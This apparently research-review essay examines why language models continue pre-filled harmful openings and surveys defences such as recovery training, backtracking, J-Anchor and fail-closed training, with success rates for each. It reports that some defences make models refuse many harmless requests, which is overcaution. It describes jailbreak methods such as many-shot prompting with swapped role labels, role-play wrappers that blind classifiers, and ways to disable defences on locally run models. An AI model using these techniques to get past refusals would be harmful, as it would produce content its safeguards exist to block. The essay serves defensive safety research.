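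The main experiment had 900 conversations. In half of them, the prompt required a particular essay. In the other half, it allowed the model to choose freely but included a statement that one kind of essay would be more useful. Compared with the control essay, a favourable essay raised the ratings by 0.95 standard deviations when it was required and by 1.24 when the model had a choice. A critical essay lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09 respectively. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) reports a 1.5-point gap, on the original seven-point scale, between the ratings of Putin's leadership after positive and negative essays written by choice.

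About three quarters of the change therefore occurred without any choice, whereas people usually change their views little, if at all, when they have none. Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay's tone may have influenced the later text, but argue that this can't explain why choice added to the effect. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and found that differences in quality didn't account for the result.

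GPT-4o wrote the essay in both conditions, so the experiment tests the effect of why the essay was written, not of who wrote it. The nearest human comparison is the petition experiment in which Burger and Caldwell paid some students a dollar to sign. The two prompts differed in wording as well as in the choice they offered. One gave an order, while the other explained a need and asked politely, and that wording was still in the conversation when the model rated Putin. A polite request for one particular essay, with no mention of choice, would have been a useful control.

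Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argued that a self was unnecessary to explain any of this. They repeated the first, smaller experiment from *Kernels of Selfhood* in three ways, each time comparing an essay that GPT-4o wrote with one that the user supplied. Two versions used ordinary conversations, one through the chat website and one through the developer interface. The third put all the messages and the essay into a single block of text, labelled as coming from either the model or the user. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position in every case.

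This is good evidence that an essay can influence a model that doesn't regard it as its own. Authorship could still add to the influence, since an effect can occur under both authors and be larger under one. The critique also left out the comparison between free choice and demand, which was the basis for Lehr and colleagues' claim about a self. They replied that they had described only an imitation of human dissonance, and Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, offered new data that they said invalidated the critique's evidence.

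The three results may differ because the texts contained different amounts of argument. An essay contains several paragraphs of argument, which can affect later ratings regardless of who wrote them. The planted answers in Wang and Koch's study were single numbers with no argument, so the stated author was almost the only reason to follow them. If this explanation is right, authorship should matter least when an opening has a lot of content, as many of the most effective pre-filled openings do.

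### Swapped role labels

Research on many-shot jailbreaking has tested a change of author with harmful content. In this attack, a long prompt contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the question that the attacker wants answered. Across several models and kinds of harmful content, Anil and colleagues found that the attack followed a power law:

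−log p ≈ C × n^(−α)

p is the probability of a particular harmful reply, n is the number of example exchanges, and C and α are constants. A smaller C makes the attack stronger at every length, and a larger α increases the effect of each additional example. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of relationship for Llama 3.1 8B.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues also swapped the user and assistant labels in the examples, so that the harmful answers appeared under the user's label. This made the attack more effective, and changed C but not α. Suppose, for example, that α is 0.5 and the swap reduces C from 4 to 2. The probability of the harmful reply then rises from 37 to 61 per cent with 16 examples, and from 61 to 78 per cent with 64. Because α is the same, quadrupling the number of examples halves −log p with either labelling.

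If the attack worked because the model tends to stay consistent with its own past behaviour, attributing that behaviour to the user should have weakened it. The attack should also have weakened if the examples work as evidence of how the assistant behaves, as *Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains it. Anil and colleagues suggested instead that unusual formats are more effective because safety training rarely includes them. Replacing the labels with "Question" and "Answer" had a similar effect.

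However, changing a text's label may not change whether the model treats it as the assistant's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested this with probes trained to recognise which role label a piece of text carries. When the researchers put an entire conversation inside user labels, the probes still gave the assistant's replies an average score of 92 per cent for the assistant's role and 1 per cent for the user's, because the replies' style affected the scores more than their label did.

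So the model may still have treated the swapped examples as an assistant's answers, which makes the experiment weaker evidence against self-consistency than it first appears. This also suggests that a role label is a poor way to change authorship. In the experiments with factual questions and dilemmas, plainly stating who gave the answer had a clear effect on several models.

### The missing experiment

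None of these studies kept a harmful opening the same, changed only its stated author and measured how often the model went on to give harmful content. Most of them measured opinions or factual answers, which models have not had safety training to refuse. A direct test would use one agreeing opening in four versions:

- **Generated:** the model produces the opening itself and continues.
- **Inserted silently:** researchers place the same words at the start of the reply.
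- **Inserted and disclosed:** researchers do the same, but an earlier message says that someone else wrote the opening.
- **In the user's turn:** the words appear in the user's message, and the model begins a new reply.

The generated and silently inserted versions should give the same result under every explanation, because a standard transformer's computation depends on the earlier tokens, not on who supplied them. Clues to authorship can affect the result, but both versions contain the same ones. Even if a model detects that an opening is improbable, it can't distinguish an inserted opening from an unlikely one it sampled itself.

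Comparing these two versions is still a useful check on the experiment if researchers do it request by request, since the requests a model agrees to unprompted are probably milder than the rest. A reasoning model could show a real difference if it had planned the generated opening in its reasoning and the inserted version left that reasoning out. The difference would then come from the missing plan, which is text the model could otherwise draw on.

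The disclosed version is the main test. It needs a control message of about the same length that mentions the opening without naming an author, like Wang and Koch's neutral wording. The disclosure should name different outside authors in different trials, such as the company that deployed the model and an unknown intruder. Unlike the warning in the prefill-awareness study, it shouldn't tell the model to resist the opening.

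Moving the opening to the user's turn gives a result that is harder to interpret, because the model then writes the first words of its reply itself. This gives it a new chance to refuse, so compliance should drop whichever explanation is correct. To isolate the effect of ownership, the researchers would have to keep the opening in the user's turn and attribute it to the model in some trials and to the user in others. This would be Wang and Koch's design with a harmful request in place of a dilemma.

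| Comparison | Plain continuation | Consistency with itself | Evidence about the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited to someone else, or to nobody | Little change; any change also appears in a base model | Less harmful content when credited to someone else, mainly in the chat model | Depends on who the other author is |
| Credited to the deploying company, or to an intruder | Little change; any change also appears in a base model | No difference, since neither is the model | More harmful content when credited to the company |
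| In the user's turn, credited to the model or to the user | Little change; any change also appears in a base model | More harmful content when credited to the model | Depends on how much the model trusts the user |

Researchers could use a base model to control for what the assistant-trained model could have learned from ordinary text. They should measure the share of replies with harmful content, as in Kwon's experiments. They would present the conversation as a plain transcript that states in words who wrote each part. If crediting the opening to someone else reduced harmful content equally in both models, a general pattern in writing would be enough to explain the effect. The comparison still couldn't fully separate plain continuation from the evidence account, which may apply to base models too.

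Earlier studies have run parts of this experiment. Cummins and colleagues compared text from the model with text from the user, but they studied opinions about Putin. Kumaran and colleagues falsely attributed answers about latitudes to a different author. Anil and colleagues measured harmful replies, but they changed role labels in a long series of examples. These results suggest that disclosing who wrote an opening would reduce its effect in some models but not remove it, because the opening would still replace the refusal and give the model content to continue.

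The experiment would have to be fairly large to detect a small effect in recent models. GPT-5.4 adopted 13.2 per cent of the answers credited to itself and 7.9 per cent of those credited to another AI. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size in harmful replies, researchers would need about 520 independent attempts with each version, and more if they reused requests.

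## What stops a model from continuing a pre-filled opening

Researchers have found several ways to make a model refuse even after someone has pre-filled the start of its reply with agreement. Each leaves the opening in place and changes something else, so each also tests why the opening works. None of the methods below involves telling the model who wrote the opening.

### Teaching a model to turn back

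In 2024, Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Ordinary safety training lacks such examples, and adding them is known as recovery training.

This training works well against short openings. When Yang and colleagues retested it on Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the share of requests that got harmful answers after a short agreeing opening from between 54 and 65 per cent, depending on the test set, to at most 1 per cent. It was less effective against long openings. When the opening was 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the rate fell only from about 90 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent. The same training protected Qwen3.5-4B better, reducing the rate after the long opening from between 83 and 92 per cent to between 4 and 18 per cent.

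The result for short openings is what we would expect if the model were simply continuing the text. It was trained on new examples of what can follow an agreement, and its replies changed to match. The results for long openings suggest that Llama learned to abandon a reply that starts badly rather than to avoid harmful content wherever it appears. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen handled the same 500 tokens.

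Recovery training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, gave five models 50 harmless prompts worded to sound dangerous. The original models answered 92.4 per cent on average, and the recovery-trained versions 58.8 per cent. Llama3-8B fell from 98 to 26 per cent, while two other models showed no drop. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect on Llama-3.1-8B, where false refusals on a similar test rose from 7.6 to 10.0 per cent, so the effect probably depends on how researchers carry out the training.

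Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) still use the method in *INSEP*, as one part of a defence against people who edit refusal out of a model's weights. They draw a new agreeing opening for every prompt at each training step.

Backtracking is a more selective version of the same idea. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on replies that turn harmful partway through. When the model reaches a harmful passage, it outputs a special token, repeats the passage, outputs a second special token and writes a safe replacement, leaving the rest of the reply unchanged. An earlier method, resetting, discards the whole reply and starts again, which is wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is offensive.

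Sel and colleagues tested four small models on two sets of prefilling attacks. The ordinary chat versions continued with unsafe content in 52 to 77 per cent of cases, and the versions trained to backtrack did so in 5 to 9 per cent. This training teaches the model to treat the opening as a faulty draft of its own reply and correct it. The training examples never show the model denying that it wrote the opening. Claude Opus 4.5 similarly dismissed inserted reasoning as its own overthinking.

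The test assumed that an attacker can't interfere with the special tokens. That is realistic for a model on a company's servers, but someone running the model on their own computer could block the token that starts the correction.

### Training a model to ignore the opening

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, targeted the model's dependence on the opening directly. They first ran the model on the request alone and recorded p, its probabilities for the first token of the reply. Then they added an opening and trained the model to make the same prediction at every position along it, by reducing

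L = (1/n) × Σ_t D(p, q_t)

Here q_t is the model's prediction at position t, n is the number of positions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model starts its reply to the bare request with a refusal 98 per cent of the time, the training pushes it to start a refusal just as often after one word of the pre-filled opening, after two words, and so on. A small extra term trains it on ordinary refusals.

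The researchers measured added compliance, the rate of compliance with a prefill minus the rate without one. On 50 new pairs of requests and openings, it fell from 52 per cent to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36 per cent to zero in Gemma-3-27B. A test of 50 pairs could easily miss a true rate of a few per cent.

Llama's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed, from 59.4 to 58.6 per cent. The main risk of this training is that a model that has learned to answer as if the opening weren't there might also ignore the harmless prefills that developers use to set a format, which a knowledge test wouldn't detect.

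Gautam and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal states instead of its predictions, but this failed. Matching attention patterns left added compliance at 46 per cent in Llama and 36 per cent in Gemma. Matching the main internal state left it at 50 per cent in Llama and raised it to 80 per cent in Gemma. Both methods compared the model's processing of the request with and without the opening. Because the opening comes after the request, it didn't change that processing, so the training had nothing to correct.

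Training Gemma to disregard misleading hints in the user's message also reduced its added compliance after a prefill, from 52 to 34 per cent on another set of requests. This is harder to explain by self-consistency, because the hints came from the user and the model had no reason to treat them as its own words. Following hints and continuing prefills may both come from a general tendency to follow whatever the context suggests. However, the evidence is from one model, and added compliance can also fall because a model has started to comply more often without a prefill.

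### Giving refusal a backup

In many models, removing a single direction from the internal state is enough to disable refusal. Coalson and Hong tried to remove this single point of failure. Their method finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then looks for the next one, and repeats this for ten rounds. In each round it removes all the directions found so far:

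h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here h is the internal state, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. The result is called fail-closed because the model should still refuse if any one part is lost.

Most of their tests used jailbreaks in the user's prompt, but they also pre-filled the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. The average rate of harmful answers across five models fell from 49.6 to 21.7 per cent. Three models stayed at or below 5.5 per cent, but Llama3-8B remained between 83.5 and 87.5 per cent and accounted for about four fifths of the attacks that still worked.

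Llama3-8B was also the model that the method protected best against jailbreaks in the prompt, which succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time. Even with all ten directions removed, it gave harmful answers to just 1 per cent of plain harmful requests. So a model can have many backups for refusal and still continue a pre-filled opening. It may have learned to refuse only in the first words of a reply, because the training examples were complete refusals and none began partway through an answer. But if that were the whole explanation, the other models should have failed too. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefills.

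The trained models answered 79.6 per cent of the harmless prompts worded to sound dangerous, a smaller drop than recovery training caused. The comparison somewhat favours these models, because their training included 200 other prompts from the same collection.

### Checking the request

A check that reads a model's internal state at the end of the request gives the same result whether or not the reply is pre-filled, because an opening can't change how the model processes the request before it. Kwon's probe was such a check.

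In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used such a check to decide when to steer the model toward refusal. A simple classifier runs once on the prompt. If it detects harm, the system adds a refusal direction to the model's internal state throughout the reply. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

On Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens without attention, the gate reduced the success rate of an attack called prefix injection from 98.0 to 5.0 per cent. The rate was 3.3 per cent when pooled over three repeated runs. The threat model assumes that the attacker controls the prompt but not the reply, so this attack is at best closely related to prefilling.

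Most of the defence's benefit came from the classifier. When Bosco and Srinivasan applied the refusal direction to every prompt, attacks succeeded just as rarely, but the model refused 86 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 12 per cent with the gate or with no defence. The gate also did no better than a rule that returns a stock refusal whenever the classifier detects harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a harm signal in the request is enough to act on, but it does little to explain how an opening weakens refusal.

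### Keeping the refusal signal up

Yang and colleagues' method, J-Anchor, reads the request in a similar way but intervenes during the opening. They based it on measurements of the refusal and harm signals in the model's internal state. In Llama-3.1-8B, they followed both signals through 572 harmful requests, all with the same short agreeing opening. The model gave a harmful answer to 383. Scores are in standard deviations from the average for harmless conversations.

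| Signal | Outcome | Start of the opening | End of the opening | Model's continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful answer | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | No harmful answer | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harm | Harmful answer | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harm | No harmful answer | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

Where the attack succeeded, the refusal signal lost more than half its strength over the opening, while the harm signal lost about a sixth.

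The harm signal had already dropped before that. In the successful attacks, it averaged 3.80 at the role marker just before the opening. Part of the fall to 1.55 may come from the scoring, because the researchers used separate baselines for the marker and the reply. But the signal largely persists only when measured from the first inserted token. A strong signal at the marker didn't protect the model, since failed attacks had a lower average there, 3.38.

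J-Anchor reads both signals at the role marker and switches on if either is high enough. It then sets a target for the refusal signal:

target = ρ × max(refusal at the marker, harm at the marker)

If the refusal signal is below the target at any token of the opening, the method raises it to the target. It continues to intervene in the model's own text whenever refusal falls below its level at the marker. The target is the harm score times ρ, which was 3 for Llama, so a harm score of 3.8 gives a target of 11.4. With these settings, the method pushes the signal well beyond its original level, although Yang and colleagues describe this as restoring refusal.

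The table compares J-Anchor with other defences on the same requests. It gives the percentage of harmful answers after a short opening and after 500 tokens, and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B: short / long | False refusals | Qwen3.5-4B: short / long | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 / 90.4 | 7.6 | 77.3 / 91.7 | 6.0 |
| Recovery training | 0.3 / 60.1 | 10.0 | 0.3 / 6.7 | 9.2 |
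| Circuit breakers | 1.9 / 3.2 | 8.8 | 1.0 / 4.2 | 9.2 |
| Repeated role marker | 1.0 / 6.4 | 40.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 |
| J-Anchor | 1.0 / 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 6.4 |

Circuit breakers are a form of training that redirects the internal states behind harmful answers so that the model produces nonsense instead. Their success suggests that a defence can work by disrupting the content that follows the opening, without restoring refusal.

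J-Anchor's controls gave mixed results. When Llama's internal state was pushed in random directions, it still gave harmful answers 49.5 per cent of the time after the short opening, so the refusal direction mattered in that model. In Gemma-4-E4B, random directions reduced harmful answers from 82.7 to 0.3 per cent. Almost any disturbance stopped that model from continuing the opening, much as Kwon found when replacing whole internal states.

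When the researchers left the harm signal at the marker out of the target, Llama's rate of harmful answers after the long opening rose from 0.3 to 44.4 per cent. Without the initial check on the request, J-Anchor interfered with ordinary work, and Qwen3.5-4B's score on a mathematics test fell from 87 to 43 per cent.

### Starting the reply again

The repeated role marker in the table comes from an earlier method called Any-Depth Alignment, which inserts the assistant's role marker again after the opening, as if a new reply were beginning. If the model then starts to refuse, the method stops the answer. The harmful text stays in the conversation, labeled as the assistant's.

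Adding a second marker for the start of a reply after 500 tokens of a harmful answer reduced harmful answers from about 90 per cent to 6.4 per cent in Llama and to zero in Qwen3.5-4B. In Qwen3-8B, up to a third of the answers were still harmful. If the opening had committed the models to helping, the second marker shouldn't have had this effect. The models mostly went back to refusing at the new marker, much like the reasoning models that followed a harmful opening and then refused in their final answer.

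The high rate of false refusals is partly due to the measurement method, which searches the new reply for a broad list of refusal phrases. A second judge put the rates at 11.6 per cent for Llama and 20.4 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B.

### What a check on the request misses

A check on the request fails if the request doesn't look harmful. Yang and colleagues tested J-Anchor, a defence that such a check switches on, with Qwen3.5-4B. They used 100 conversations that approached a harmful goal in small steps and ended with a 500-token prefill. The check switched the defence on in 84 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful answer. It missed the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer.

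Disguised requests can have the same effect. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, a well-known role-play wrapper cut their classifier's detection rate on one model from 100 per cent to zero. Classifiers can also flag harmless requests. When Bosco and Srinivasan trained a classifier only on plain prompts, it learned to recognise jailbreak templates, and in several models it flagged every harmless request they placed inside a template.

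The check also finds nothing if the request is harmless and the harm begins in the opening. Sel and colleagues designed backtracking for such replies, which start well and then turn toxic. Catching them requires checking the reply itself.

### Whether a cure is evidence about authorship

These defences show that a model can stop following an opening without first recognising that someone else wrote it. They are weaker evidence about why it followed the opening, because a defence can work without reversing the cause. Even if a model followed openings to stay consistent with what it took to be its own words, recovery training could teach it to contradict them, and J-Anchor could still push it into refusing.

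Repeating the role marker is more informative because it adds no training or refusal signal and leaves the supposed commitment in place. It supports the view that refusal depends on position in the reply. But a new marker might also indicate that the earlier text belongs to a finished turn, which a model could treat as less binding.

Researchers could test whether recovery training weakens a tendency towards self-consistency by giving a trained model the planted answers that Wang and Koch credited to different authors. If it does, the model should be less inclined than before training to prefer an answer because the prompt calls it the model's own. If the training only changes what follows a harmful beginning, that preference should stay the same.

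None of these methods uses a model's ability to recognise foreign text. The warning that made Claude Opus 4.5 more resistant comes closest, but it also included an instruction to resist. A defence based on recognition could catch a harmful opening after an innocent request. But detection alone would not be enough, because Opus 4.5 followed most of the answer openings it later identified as inserted. The defence would also have to handle imitation, which reduced the model's detection of such openings to zero.

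A company that hosts a model can have its software record which tokens a developer supplied and reject or label them, without relying on the model to recognise them. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out that record and switch off J-Anchor or a gate just as easily. Recovery training and the other trained defences come with the weights, but further training may remove them, as it removed the refusals of Qi and colleagues' Llama model.
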